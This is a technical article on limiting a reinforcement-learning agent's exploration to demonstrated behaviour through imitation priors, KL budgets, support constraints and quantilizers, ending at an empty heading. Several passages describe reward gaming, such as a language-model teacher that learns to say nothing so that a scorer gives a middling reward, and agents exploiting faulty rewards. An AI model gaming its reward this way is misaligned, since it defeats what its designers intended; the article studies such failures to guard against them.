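# Restricting a Learning Agent's Exploration to Demonstrated Behaviour

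## Exploration, demonstrations and the idea of human-recognisable behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Some of the trials do damage, and many look like nothing a person would do. One remedy is to keep the agent's experiments close to demonstrations, which are recordings of people or other competent systems doing the task or something similar. Designers hope that the agent will learn faster, because it wastes less time on pointless actions, and that its behaviour while learning will stay within the range of what people know how to deal with. The gain in speed is fairly easy to explain. It is harder to say whether the behaviour will stay in that range, especially in situations nobody demonstrated, and the answer depends on what "close" means.

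### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each step the agent is in some state, a description of its situation, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means adjusting the policy to increase the total reward. Learning usually proceeds in episodes, which are runs that each start afresh.

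In cliffworld, the teaching example in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the agent is a bird that has to walk to a goal without falling off a cliff. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for walking off the cliff and loses 1 for every other step, so the best policy is the shortest route that avoids the cliff. The bird doesn't know any of these numbers at the start. It has to walk off the cliff to learn about the penalty, unless something other than its own experience steers it away.

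Most agents face a harder problem than the bird. A robot's camera, for example, rarely captures everything that matters. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents it as a simplification to assume that observations reveal the full state. When that assumption fails, two situations can look identical to the agent but require different actions.

An agent that always repeated the best action it had found so far would never discover a better one, so agents have to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. The crudest method is uniform exploration, in which the agent chooses each available action with equal probability.

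### Why undirected trials are slow, and directed ones still dangerous

Whitehead (1991) analysed how slow undirected search can be when a learner gets a reward only on reaching the goal and begins with no preference among actions. Such a learner moves at random until its first success. If a random action that changes the distance to the goal is more likely to increase it than to reduce it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance to the goal. Even with a small bias, such as 55 steps away from the goal for every 45 towards it, the search time quickly becomes very large as that distance increases. Whitehead gives the example of a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random. In the same setting, a learner that can watch others perform the task needs time at most linear in the number of states.

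The same arithmetic applies to the video game Montezuma's Revenge. To reach the first key, a player must climb down a ladder and a rope, take a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of doing all this by accident is the product of the chances of getting each part right. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that uniformly random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

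Not all exploration is this slow. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for reaching a goal in a deterministic world, a simple change in how the designer represents or initialises the task makes learning from scratch tractable. Slowness alone is therefore a weak argument for demonstrations, because designers can often fix it by directing the agent towards what it has not yet tried.

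Amodei and colleagues point out that two common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations: epsilon-greedy exploration, which occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max, which treats unexplored actions as promising. They add that a strategy that follows one bad plan coherently over a long period could do more harm than random actions. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. When designers can list the catastrophes beforehand, they can program the agent to avoid them. A robot helicopter, for example, can override its policy when it gets too close to the ground. For an agent running a power grid, the list would be very long and probably incomplete.

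### Demonstrations as a baseline

Amodei and colleagues include the use of demonstrations among six general routes to safer exploration. They first suggest that recordings of near-optimal behaviour might remove the need for exploration altogether. If the agent still has to learn, demonstrations could supply a baseline policy, so that "exploration away from the baseline policy can be limited in magnitude". The proposal is a single short paragraph, with no measure of magnitude and no proof. Its purpose is to prevent catastrophes. Other researchers have since developed the idea that the agent's behaviour should also look human.

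The simplest way to restrict exploration to demonstrated behaviour would be to let the agent take an action only if it has already seen a demonstrator take that action in the same state. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider this rule adequate for a weak agent in a simple environment but hopeless elsewhere, because the exact same state hardly ever recurs in a complex world. And if the world changes over time, an action that was once safe in a given state may no longer be safe there.

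The agent therefore needs something that generalises. The demonstrators follow some rule, the demonstrator policy, which nobody can observe directly. A designer can train a model on the recordings to estimate this policy, and a model used in this way to steer or limit exploration is called an imitation prior. *Parrot* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the intuition behind it. A person facing a new task with objects on a table will try grasping or stacking them, without relearning how to move an arm. The imitation prior in *Parrot* turns random noise into robot movements like those that succeeded in earlier tasks. It makes useful movements more likely but leaves every possible movement available to the agent.

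Leaving every action available is useful because demonstrators are seldom perfect, and an agent held too close to their behaviour will inherit their mistakes. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a method for training robots with a human on hand to intervene, is based partly on the observation that a persistent penalty for departing from human actions can also block beneficial departures. It instead uses a "Human Action Fence", a neighbourhood of acceptable actions learned from demonstrations and interventions.

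### Ten correct choices

Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row, with ten actions to choose from each time. An agent that explores uniformly will succeed on average once in ten billion (10^10) tries. With an imitation prior that puts probability 0.5 on the correct action at each step, it will succeed on average once in 1,024 (2^10) tries. The prior makes the search roughly ten million times shorter even though it is wrong half the time.

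Suppose also that one of the ten actions is harmful and that the prior gives it probability 0.001 at every step. This small probability might come from a demonstrator's mistake, or from a model that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the steps are independent, the chance of taking 1,000 of them without harm is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one harmful action is about 63%.

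Uniform exploration, which picks the harmful action one time in ten, has a slightly higher risk of causing harm in its first ten steps than exploration with the prior has in 1,000. The prior therefore makes exploration much safer, but not safe enough for a setting where a single harmful action is unacceptable. If each try runs to its full ten steps, the agent will take about 10,000 steps before its first success, and on average about ten of them will be harmful. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps down to 1%, the prior would have to give the harmful action a probability of about one in 100,000. Few sets of recordings are large enough to distinguish that probability from one in 1,000 in any particular state. Safety depends on how rare the prior makes harmful actions, which is harder to estimate from recordings than the common actions that determine how quickly the agent succeeds.

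### What "human-recognisable" can mean

Requiring an agent to act in a recognisably human way can mean any of three things. The weakest requirement is that each action be something a person might do in that state. A stronger one is that the whole sequence of actions be one a person might actually follow. The third is that the outcome be of a kind that people have produced before.

An agent can take actions that are each recognisably human and still produce a sequence that is not. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. They rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive, while limiting how far it could stray from an imitation of human text. The model learned to say nothing; the student then said nothing either, and the scoring system gave an empty reply a middling score.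 A human teacher might let one remark pass in silence, but staying silent through a whole conversation is not recognisable as teaching.

Small departures can also add up in the world outside the agent. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied a simulated insulin controller for patients with type 1 diabetes, whose training reward put saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. A controller that tended to give slightly less insulin than a reference policy stayed close to that policy in every dose, yet left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Even at its best setting, a limit on the difference between doses gave a health score no better than the reference policy's own (about −73,400 against −72,600, where higher is better). A limit on the states and actions the controller visited over time raised the score to about −48,900. The reference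 policy in this simulation was not recorded from a doctor, but the mechanism would be the same if it had been.

An agent can also reach a familiar outcome by an unfamiliar route. Salimans and Chen gave their game-playing agent one recorded demonstration that scored 71,500, and the agent learned to score 74,500. Expert players report scores more than ten times as high, so the agent's score was within human reach. But the agent achieved it partly by exploiting a key that reappears after a certain time. Salimans and Chen had not known about this feature of the game, though some expert may well have. What counts as recognisable depends on whose behaviour is recorded, and one person's behaviour is a narrow sample of what people do.

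### Recognisable, predictable and safe

Recognisable behaviour need not be predictable. Under the imitation prior of the ten-choice task, every action might be one that demonstrators take, yet an observer who guessed the most likely action at each step would get all ten right in only one of 1,024 episodes on average. Behaviour can also be predictable without being recognisable, as when a factory arm repeats the same inhuman swing all day. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects given the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer work out the goal. Its experiments support the claim that the two can conflict. For example, a robot reaching for one of two cups may have to exaggerate its movement to one side to show which one is its goal, and an observer who already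 knew the goal would not expect that movement.

Whether behaviour is safe is a separate question from whether people have demonstrated it or would recognise it as human. A robot vacuum cleaner that zigzags about a room is harmless, though no person sweeps that way. Human drivers speed and roll through stop signs, which is recognisable but dangerous. According to the WSJ's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), police pulled over one of the company's robotaxis for an illegal U-turn, and people have reported others making "California stops", in which the car doesn't fully stop. Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, jokingly made the same comparison about a study in which Tesla's system exceeded speed limits and misread road signs. Yet Waymo also reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human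 drivers over 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. A car that reproduced average human driving exactly, crashes included, would show no reduction.

### Measuring the distance: KL divergence

To limit exploration "in magnitude", a designer needs a number for how far the agent's policy is from the imitation prior. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Write π for the agent's policy and β for the prior. In a given state s,

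$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}$$

To calculate the KL divergence, one divides the agent's probability for each action a by the prior's, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results using the agent's probabilities. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Cohen and colleagues interpret it in terms of evidence. Suppose you are watching actions without knowing whether the agent or the prior is producing them. If it is the agent, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for this that you should expect to collect.

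The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If an agent always makes the correct choice in the ten-choice task, its divergence at each step, measured from agent to prior, is the logarithm of 1/0.5, about 0.69 nats. In the reverse order the divergence is infinite, because the prior gives some probability to actions that the agent never takes. Designers who want a safety limit generally put the agent first. The agent can then drop most of what demonstrators do for a modest penalty, but the penalty is infinite if it does something to which the prior gives probability zero. The agent therefore has to stay inside the prior's support, the set of actions or sequences with nonzero probability.

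Divergence also accumulates. The total over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so an average of 0.01 nats per step, which seems strict, comes to 10 nats over 1,000 steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise thinking in terms of the total. A designer can cap it with a KL budget, which limits the total divergence over an episode or the agent's lifetime.

In the ten-choice task, making all ten correct choices with certainty uses about 0.69 nats of the budget per choice, or 6.93 in total. Taking the harmful action once with certainty, and otherwise following the prior, uses 6.91 nats, the logarithm of 1,000. A budget large enough to guarantee success therefore also lets the agent take the harmful action with certainty, and does not prevent it from doing so if the reward happens to favour that action. Even one nat, used at a single step, can raise the probability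 of the harmful action there from 0.1% to about 22%. With a budget of zero, the agent has to copy the prior exactly, including its 63% chance of doing harm at least once in 1,000 steps.

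## How demonstrations are turned into limits on exploration

The calculations so far took the imitation prior as given, but in practice a designer has to build one from recordings and then connect it to the learning algorithm. The prior can be the agent's starting point, a reference that the agent loses reward for departing from, or a filter on the available actions. It can also translate the agent's choices into movements like those demonstrated, or alternate with the agent's own policy in choosing actions. Some of these limits are hard, meaning that the agent can't get past them however much reward it would gain. Others are soft, and some fade as training goes on.

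### Recording behaviour and fitting the prior

The data are a set of trajectories, each listing the states that occurred and the action the demonstrator took in each state. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, used 400 recordings of people operating a simulated robot arm in a kitchen by remote control, but they also recorded 85,000 runs of a planning program for a maze and 37,000 runs of a script for a block-stacking task. Singh and colleagues recorded 50,000 short runs of scripted robot controllers, keeping only those that ended with the robot successfully grasping or moving an object. An agent that stays close to scripted data will behave like the script, which may or may not look human.

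The designer then chooses a model β with adjustable parameters θ and fits it by maximum likelihood. This means finding the parameters that make the N recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\beta_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

With plenty of data, fitting the prior by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising KL(demonstrator ‖ prior), the KL divergence from the demonstrator policy to the prior. This carries a heavy penalty if the prior gives almost no probability to something that demonstrators do, but very little penalty for the opposite mistake. Giving probability 0.001 to a harmful action that demonstrators never take, for example, adds only about 0.001 nats per recorded step, the logarithm of 1/0.999. Maximum likelihood therefore tends to produce priors that cover everything in the recordings and also give a little probability to behaviour outside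 them.

A model can also misrepresent the demonstrations if its distribution has the wrong shape. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left (a steering value of −1) and half pass it on the right (+1). If the designer fits a single Gaussian (bell curve) to these values, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The most probable action under this prior is to drive straight at the obstacle, which no driver did. Singh and colleagues blame this kind of misfit for the poor results of a Gaussian policy on their robot recordings. Designers often prefer generative models, which turn random noise into actions and can represent several separate peaks.

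### Starting from the prior and training freely

The simplest method is to copy the prior's parameters into the agent's policy. The agent then learns by ordinary trial and error, starting with trials that look like the demonstrations. The algorithm doesn't use the prior after the copying step, so the limit is soft and fades as the agent learns.

An agent that starts from demonstrated behaviour can drift away from it before learning anything useful. Pertsch and colleagues started an agent from their prior and continued training with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that gives the agent a bonus proportional to its policy's entropy, a measure of randomness. The agent quickly drifted away from the prior because the bonus pulled it towards random trials. With n available actions, the KL divergence from a policy to uniform exploration is ln n minus the policy's entropy, so rewarding entropy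 is the same as penalising departures from uniform exploration.

Designers still let reward change a pretrained policy directly. *OGPO* (2026), for example, is a method for full fine-tuning of generative control policies.

### Penalising divergence from the prior

To keep the prior in force, the designer can subtract a penalty from the reward. Write Q(a) for the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in the current state. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

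$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the agent to the prior, and λ is the price per nat. To find the optimum, define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\beta(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b\beta(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = λ ln(π\*(a)/β(a)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

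$$\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the agent's policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Under π\*, each action's probability is proportional to its prior probability times exp(value/λ). The same formula holds over several steps, as long as the value, Q, also subtracts future penalties. Pertsch and colleagues give a version for whole trajectories, in which a trajectory's prior probability is multiplied by the exponential of its total reward.

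Suppose a harmful action has prior probability 0.001 and the reward overrates it by 10, while every other action has value 0. With λ = 1, its weight is 0.001 × e^10, or about 22, and the other actions have a combined weight of 0.999, so the agent takes it about 96% of the time. With λ = 5, its weight is 0.001 × e², or about 0.0074, so the agent takes it about 0.7% of the time.

The higher λ makes the harmful action much less likely at any single step, but over 1,000 independent steps the agent is still almost certain (99.9%) to take it at least once. The higher λ also discourages useful departures from the prior. Suppose the prior is split evenly between two safe actions, one of which is better by 1. The agent picks the better one 73% of the time with λ = 1, but only 55% of the time with λ = 5. λ has to be set relative to the errors in the reward, which is difficult because a designer who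 knew those errors would correct them.

The penalty is soft because few neural networks give any action a probability of exactly zero. It does not fade while λ is fixed, but many designers let the algorithm adjust λ. In the method of Pertsch and colleagues, the designer sets a target divergence, and the algorithm raises λ when the agent's divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. The penalty for departing from the prior therefore weakens while the agent stays close to it. Pertsch and colleagues set the target at 1 nat for the maze and 5 nats for the two robot tasks, measured each time the agent chooses a short sequence of actions. In the example above, a policy could take the harmful action about 80% of the time before its divergence reached 5 nats.

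### Allowing only actions inside the prior's support

A cut-off prevents a large expected reward from outweighing an action's low probability under the prior. The designer picks a threshold, and the agent may not take any action whose probability falls below it. A threshold of 0.01 rules out the harmful action in the example, but it also rules out any useful action that demonstrators took less than 1% of the time.

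Biza, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics*, apply a threshold to a simulated robot arm that has thousands of places to reach for. Their prior is a network trained on policies for tasks the robot has already solved, and it scores how likely each action is to be the best one for any of those tasks. On exploratory steps, the agent chooses uniformly among only the actions that score above the threshold. On all other steps, it takes the action with the highest estimated value, whatever its score. Under the usual schedule, exploratory steps become rarer during training, so the limit applies less often. A low threshold made exploration succeed much more often, because the training data marked only one best action per task and left out many equally good ones, but a designer worried about accidents would want a high threshold.

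Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) and BEAR limit the value-based choices as well. Both were designed for learning from a fixed set of recordings, without exploration. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) explain in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* why a limit is necessary there. A network that estimates values may greatly overestimate the value of an action that never occurs in the recordings. An agent that learns only from recordings cannot test the action, so it keeps preferring it. An exploring agent corrects the estimate by trying the action, but this is risky if the action is harmful.

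With a finite list of states and actions, BCQ simply ignores any action that the recordings do not contain for that state. For continuous actions, where exact matches are rare, it works as follows:

1. Fit a variational autoencoder, a generative model that turns the state and some random noise into an action, to the recordings. The fit maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, because the exact value is too hard to compute.
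2. In the current state, generate ten candidate actions.
3. Let a second network adjust each candidate to raise its estimated value, by at most a fixed amount Φ.
4. Take the adjusted candidate with the highest estimated value.

During training, BCQ learns from two value estimates and puts 75% of the weight on the lower one, which discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar states. If Φ is zero and there is only one candidate action, the agent only imitates the demonstrations. If Φ covers the whole range of actions and there are unlimited candidates, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning, which takes the action with the highest estimated value.

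Choosing among a few candidates limits how often a bad reward can lead the agent to a harmful action, which the KL penalty does not. If Φ is zero and the generative model produces the harmful action with probability 0.001, the chance that it appears among ten candidates is about 1%. The agent can't take it more often than that, however much the reward overrates it. With 1,000 candidates, the chance rises to 63%. The limit holds as long as the designer keeps Φ and the number of candidates fixed, but it depends on how rarely the generative model produces harmful actions.

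Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue that BCQ stays too close to the recorded frequencies. If the demonstrator acted almost at random, an agent that must match those frequencies will act almost at random too, even when the data show which actions are good. BEAR's defining rule restricts only the support:

$$\beta(a\mid s)<\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(a\mid s)=0$$

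The agent may distribute its probability freely, but only within the support. BEAR can't apply this hard rule directly because the demonstrator's true probabilities are unknown. Instead, at each training step, the algorithm draws a few actions from the agent and a few from the recordings, and computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the two samples. This measure is small when actions from different samples resemble each other about as much as actions from the same sample do. BEAR then raises the estimated value of the agent's actions while keeping the discrepancy, averaged over states, below 0.05. This constraint stays in force throughout training, but it is softer than the original rule because close agreement in some states can offset a large departure in another.

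### Letting the agent choose the input of a generative model

Another method has the agent act permanently through a generative model. The agent chooses the model's input, and the model turns it into an action.

PARROT, the method of Singh and colleagues, uses a normalising flow, an invertible function f that turns a noise vector z into an action a = f(z; s). Because f is invertible, the designer can compute the exact probability density of every recorded action and fit f by maximum likelihood:

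$$\beta(a\mid s)=p(z)\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial a}\right|,\qquad z=f^{-1}(a;s)$$

Here p is a standard Gaussian, and the determinant accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around the action. The agent starts a new task by drawing z from p, so its first trials are samples from the prior. The robot executes f(z; s), and the learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust how the agent chooses z.

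Invertibility also lets the agent take any action, so the limit is soft. Suppose that in some state f(z) = 0.1z, so that demonstrated actions cluster within a few tenths of zero. An action of 1 requires z = 10, and a standard Gaussian gives a value that far from zero less than once in 10^22 draws. A new agent draws z from this Gaussian, so it will practically never try that action. But if larger values of z bring more reward, training can shift the agent towards them while f stays fixed.

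SPiRL, the method of Pertsch and colleagues, generates short sequences of actions called skills:

1. Cut the recordings into pieces of equal length.
2. Train an encoder to compress each piece into a code of ten numbers, and a decoder to turn the code back into actions.
3. Train a skill prior that predicts, from the current state, which codes demonstrators would use.
4. On the new task, let the agent choose a code, execute the whole decoded sequence, and choose again.
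5. Update the agent on the reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the skill prior.

SPiRL combines a generative model with the adjustable penalty described earlier, so its limit on exploration is soft but persistent. The decoder receives only the code, not the state, so the robot can't react to anything that happens during a skill, such as someone stepping in its way. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) describes several successors, including ASPiRe, which learns separate priors from different datasets and weights them, and SkiMo, which also predicts the results of skills to plan.

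The newest methods use diffusion policies, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps until an action remains. In the deterministic versions, the same state and starting noise always give the same action. Training such a policy directly on reward is difficult because the algorithm has to trace the effect of each parameter through all the steps. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) leave the diffusion policy unchanged and train a small second policy to choose the starting noise. Their method, DSRL, only needs to submit noise and see the resulting action, so in principle it could adapt a proprietary model without access to its parameters.

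Different noise vectors often lead to nearly the same action, and DSRL exploits this. It first learns the value of actions from the robot's experience. It then trains another network to predict the value of the action each noise vector produces, including for vectors the robot has never used. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) applies this method to robots that move among people. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) uses it to fine-tune general-purpose robot policies that respond with a delay. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) drops the second policy and searches for a single noise vector to use in every state.

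With DSRL, the agent can execute only actions that the frozen model produces for some noise vector. This limit is strict and does not weaken over time. It would keep the agent to demonstrated behaviour if the model could produce only that behaviour.

### Why unusual inputs can produce undemonstrated actions

Training makes a diffusion policy's outputs match the demonstrations when the noise comes from a standard Gaussian. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that the match need not hold if the agent chooses the noise in any other way.

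One reason to limit the noise is that the agent can otherwise choose values outside the range the model was trained on. A vector of 100 independent standard Gaussian numbers nearly always has a length between 8 and 12. The model may accept a vector of length 50, but no training example corrected its output there, so the result can be almost anything. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (Simsir and Oguz, 2026) shows this on a simulated running robot. With lengths of up to 100 allowed, DSRL drifted towards long vectors and the robot's performance fell. The limit in this test was deliberately loose, so the result shows what can go wrong without a tight one.

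A noise vector of normal length can be unusual too. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* reports that DSRL fails when applied directly to large robot models that output many actions at once, so it repeats one noise vector across the whole sequence. The model was trained on noise that varied independently at each step, so the repeated pattern is unlike anything in its training.

Even ordinary noise can produce an undemonstrated action. In the earlier example, drivers pass an obstacle by steering at −1 or +1. A generative model's output usually changes continuously with its input noise, so if some noise gives −1 and some gives +1, some noise in between must give 0, which steers into the obstacle. For example, if the model is tanh(20z), which rises steeply from −1 to +1 around z = 0, random Gaussian noise produces steering values between −0.5 and 0.5 only about 2% of the time. But an agent whose reward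 mistakenly favours driving straight can choose z = 0, the most probable value of the Gaussian, every time.

Designers therefore restrict the model's input. BCQ clips each noise value to between −0.5 and 0.5, and SPiRL keeps each number in a skill code between −2 and 2. *ReFORM* (2026), like BEAR, aims to stay within the demonstrated support. It trains its model on noise drawn uniformly from a ball of fixed radius instead of from an unbounded Gaussian, so no training noise lies outside the ball. These restrictions exclude extreme noise, but they all still allow z = 0.

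Simsir and Oguz add a learned shift Δ to Gaussian noise ε and limit how large the shift can be. For a constant shift, the KL divergence from the shifted Gaussian to the original is exactly half the squared length of Δ. They use this as an approximation for shifts that vary, and cap the average squared length, at 0.35 in most experiments. A penalty with an adjustable weight enforces the cap, much as in SPiRL, so the limit is soft and lasts throughout training.

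Because the cap applies to an average over states, an agent that does not shift the noise in 99% of states could use a shift of length 5.9 in the remaining 1%. A small shift can also change the action a great deal. In the steering example, moving every draw between −1.28 and 1.28 to zero gives an average squared shift of about 0.35 and makes the car drive straight at the obstacle about 80% of the time. This shift violates the approximation's assumption that the shift changes little from one draw to the next, but the cap alone does not rule it out.

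### Priors that depend on recent actions

All the priors so far take the current state as input, which causes trouble when the new task looks different from the recordings. *SFP* (Bagatella, Christen and Hilliges, 2022) gives the example of a surveying robot that learned in a simple room and must then work on a construction site. The lighting and terrain are new, but moving steadily in one direction is still more useful than jittering on the spot. The paper's state-free prior therefore predicts the next action from previous actions alone, and in most experiments from just the last one.

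The prior takes turns with the agent's policy. At each step, the agent draws its action from the mixture

$$\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=(1-m)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+m\,\beta(a_t\mid a_{t-1})$$

where m, between 0 and 1, is the probability of following the prior. A small network sets m separately for each state:

1. Fit the prior to recordings of simple movements, such as reaching for random points.
2. In each state, compute m and draw an action from the mixture.
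3. Update the value estimates and the policy from the resulting reward.
4. Raise m in states where the prior's actions have a higher estimated value than the policy's, and lower it where they have a lower one.

The limit is soft, and it weakens wherever the agent comes to rate its own choices above the prior's. Bagatella and colleagues use a mixture because the other methods are poorly suited to this kind of prior. A robot arm may reach the same position from the left or from the right, and the prior will predict a different next movement in each case. A policy that receives only the position can't match both predictions, so a KL penalty would train it towards a target it can't reach. Building the prior into the robot's controls, as PARROT does, would make the result of each choice depend on past actions that the agent doesn't observe.

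A state-free prior can make a robot's arm sweep as smoothly as a person's, but it can't distinguish a floor from an electrical outlet. It also can't rule out an action, because its probabilities are averaged with those of the agent's own policy. If the policy takes a harmful action 96% of the time and m is 0.5, the robot takes it at least 48% of the time, even if the prior gives it zero probability. Under the KL penalty, the same prior would have excluded the action, because the prior's probability multiplies the agent's preference. The value of m also depends on the agent's own estimates, so when the reward overrates the harmful action, the agent rates the policy's choices above the prior's, and m falls in exactly the states where the prior would have helped.

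## Theorems for a demonstrator whose policy is known exactly

A prior learned from recordings has errors, which cause separate problems. To see the most the limits can guarantee, suppose the designer knows the demonstrator policy exactly and uses it as the prior, so β stands for both. Suppose also that demonstrators cause a certain harmful event in one episode out of a million, and that the agent's reward mistakenly favours this event over everything else. Whether the event happens depends only on the agent's choices. The highest probability the event can reach then ranges from 0.01% to 100%, depending on the limit.

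### Events that demonstrators never cause

A support limit forbids every action to which β gives probability zero, and this also rules out some sequences of events. If the environment allows a sequence but demonstrators never produce it, the sequence must include an action that they never take in the state where it occurs. The agent can't take that action either, so it can't complete the sequence, however much reward it would gain.

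The limit does not restrict events that demonstrators cause, however rarely, so the agent may make certain an event that they cause only one time in a million. This gap is serious because the probability that a person will do something is rarely exactly zero. A driver who would never choose to turn into oncoming traffic may still do it once in many millions of trips, through tiredness or a misread sign.

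### Rare events under a KL budget

A KL budget measured from agent to demonstrator includes the support limit and also puts a price on making rare events common. Let p be the event's probability under the demonstrator and x its probability under the agent. The cheapest way to reach x is to change only how often the event happens and otherwise to act as the demonstrator would. Over the whole episode this costs

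$$x\ln\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}$$

If p is one in a million, a budget of 1 nat allows the event's probability to rise to about 9.5%, a budget of 4.6 nats to about 38%, and a budget of 10 nats to about 76%. Making the event certain requires 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million.

Making the event rarer helps little, because the number of nats needed to raise its probability to a given level depends on the logarithm of p. A limit of one nat still lets the agent raise the probability of an event a million times rarer than this one to about 4.3%. The agent approaches these worst cases only if its reward favours the event, but a designer who could rule that out would have little need for the limit.

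### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a limit under which rare events stay rare. Taylor's quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected reward and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the demonstrator's probability. It then chooses among these in the same proportions as the demonstrator would. An "action" here can be a whole plan for an episode. The probability Q(a) that the quantilizer chooses action a therefore satisfies

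$$Q(a)\le\frac{\beta(a)}{q}$$

If every action has some hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, multiplying by the cost and adding up over actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a\beta(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected cost is thus at most 1/q times the demonstrator's, even if the designer knows nothing about the cost function. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of q = 0.01, for which the bound is 100 times the demonstrator's expected cost.

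With q = 0.01, the quantilizer can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000. Its KL divergence from the demonstrator is at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats. An agent restricted only by that KL limit could make the same event about 3,800 times as likely as the quantilizer could. KL divergence is an average, so an agent can have a very large probability ratio on one event and still meet the limit by staying close to the demonstrator on everything else. The quantilizer caps the ratio for every action. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* places both limits in one family of divergences, with the average log-ratio (KL) at order 1 and the largest log-ratio at order infinity. Penalising the average gives the exponentially weighted policy derived earlier, and penalising the largest gives a quantilizer.

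The stricter limit also restricts useful behaviour. In the ten-choice task, where the prior succeeds in one episode out of 1,024, a quantilizer that ranks whole episodes with q = 0.01 succeeds in about 10% of episodes. A 4.6-nat budget would allow success in about 75%.

A designer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N candidates from β and taking the one with the highest expected reward. According to a comment in *Explained simply quantilizers*, this is almost as good and simpler to build. Any event is then at most N times as likely as it is under the demonstrator, as with BCQ when its candidates are left unadjusted.

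### When the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the hidden cost never being negative. Suppose half of what demonstrators do has a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100, so their average cost is zero. For a quantilizer with q = 0.5, the guarantee would limit the expected cost to twice that average, which is also zero. But if the reward favours the costly half, the quantilizer will choose only from that half and incur a cost of 100 every time.

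*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on how far, and in which direction, true performance can differ from the reward the designer wrote down. Carey calls this difference a hidden remainder and assumes that it averages at least −k under the demonstrator. If the remainder is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected written reward minus k/q. Taylor's optimality theorem adds that no other strategy with the same cap on the probability ratio can guarantee more, and that a strategy that takes actions the demonstrator never takes can do arbitrarily badly. But if the remainder can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If it has a lower bound but no upper bound, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or simply maximising the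 written reward, and a quantilizer does worse than the better of the two.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In all three, quantilizers got more true reward than agents trained only on the faulty reward. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward but is rewarded for leaning, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although Video Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's other conditions. The theorem assumes exact access to β, but Carey had to learn the top-ranked behaviour from a limited number of recordings. Video Pinball had 380 recordings, so the top 1% was only about four.

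### KL in the other direction, and total variation

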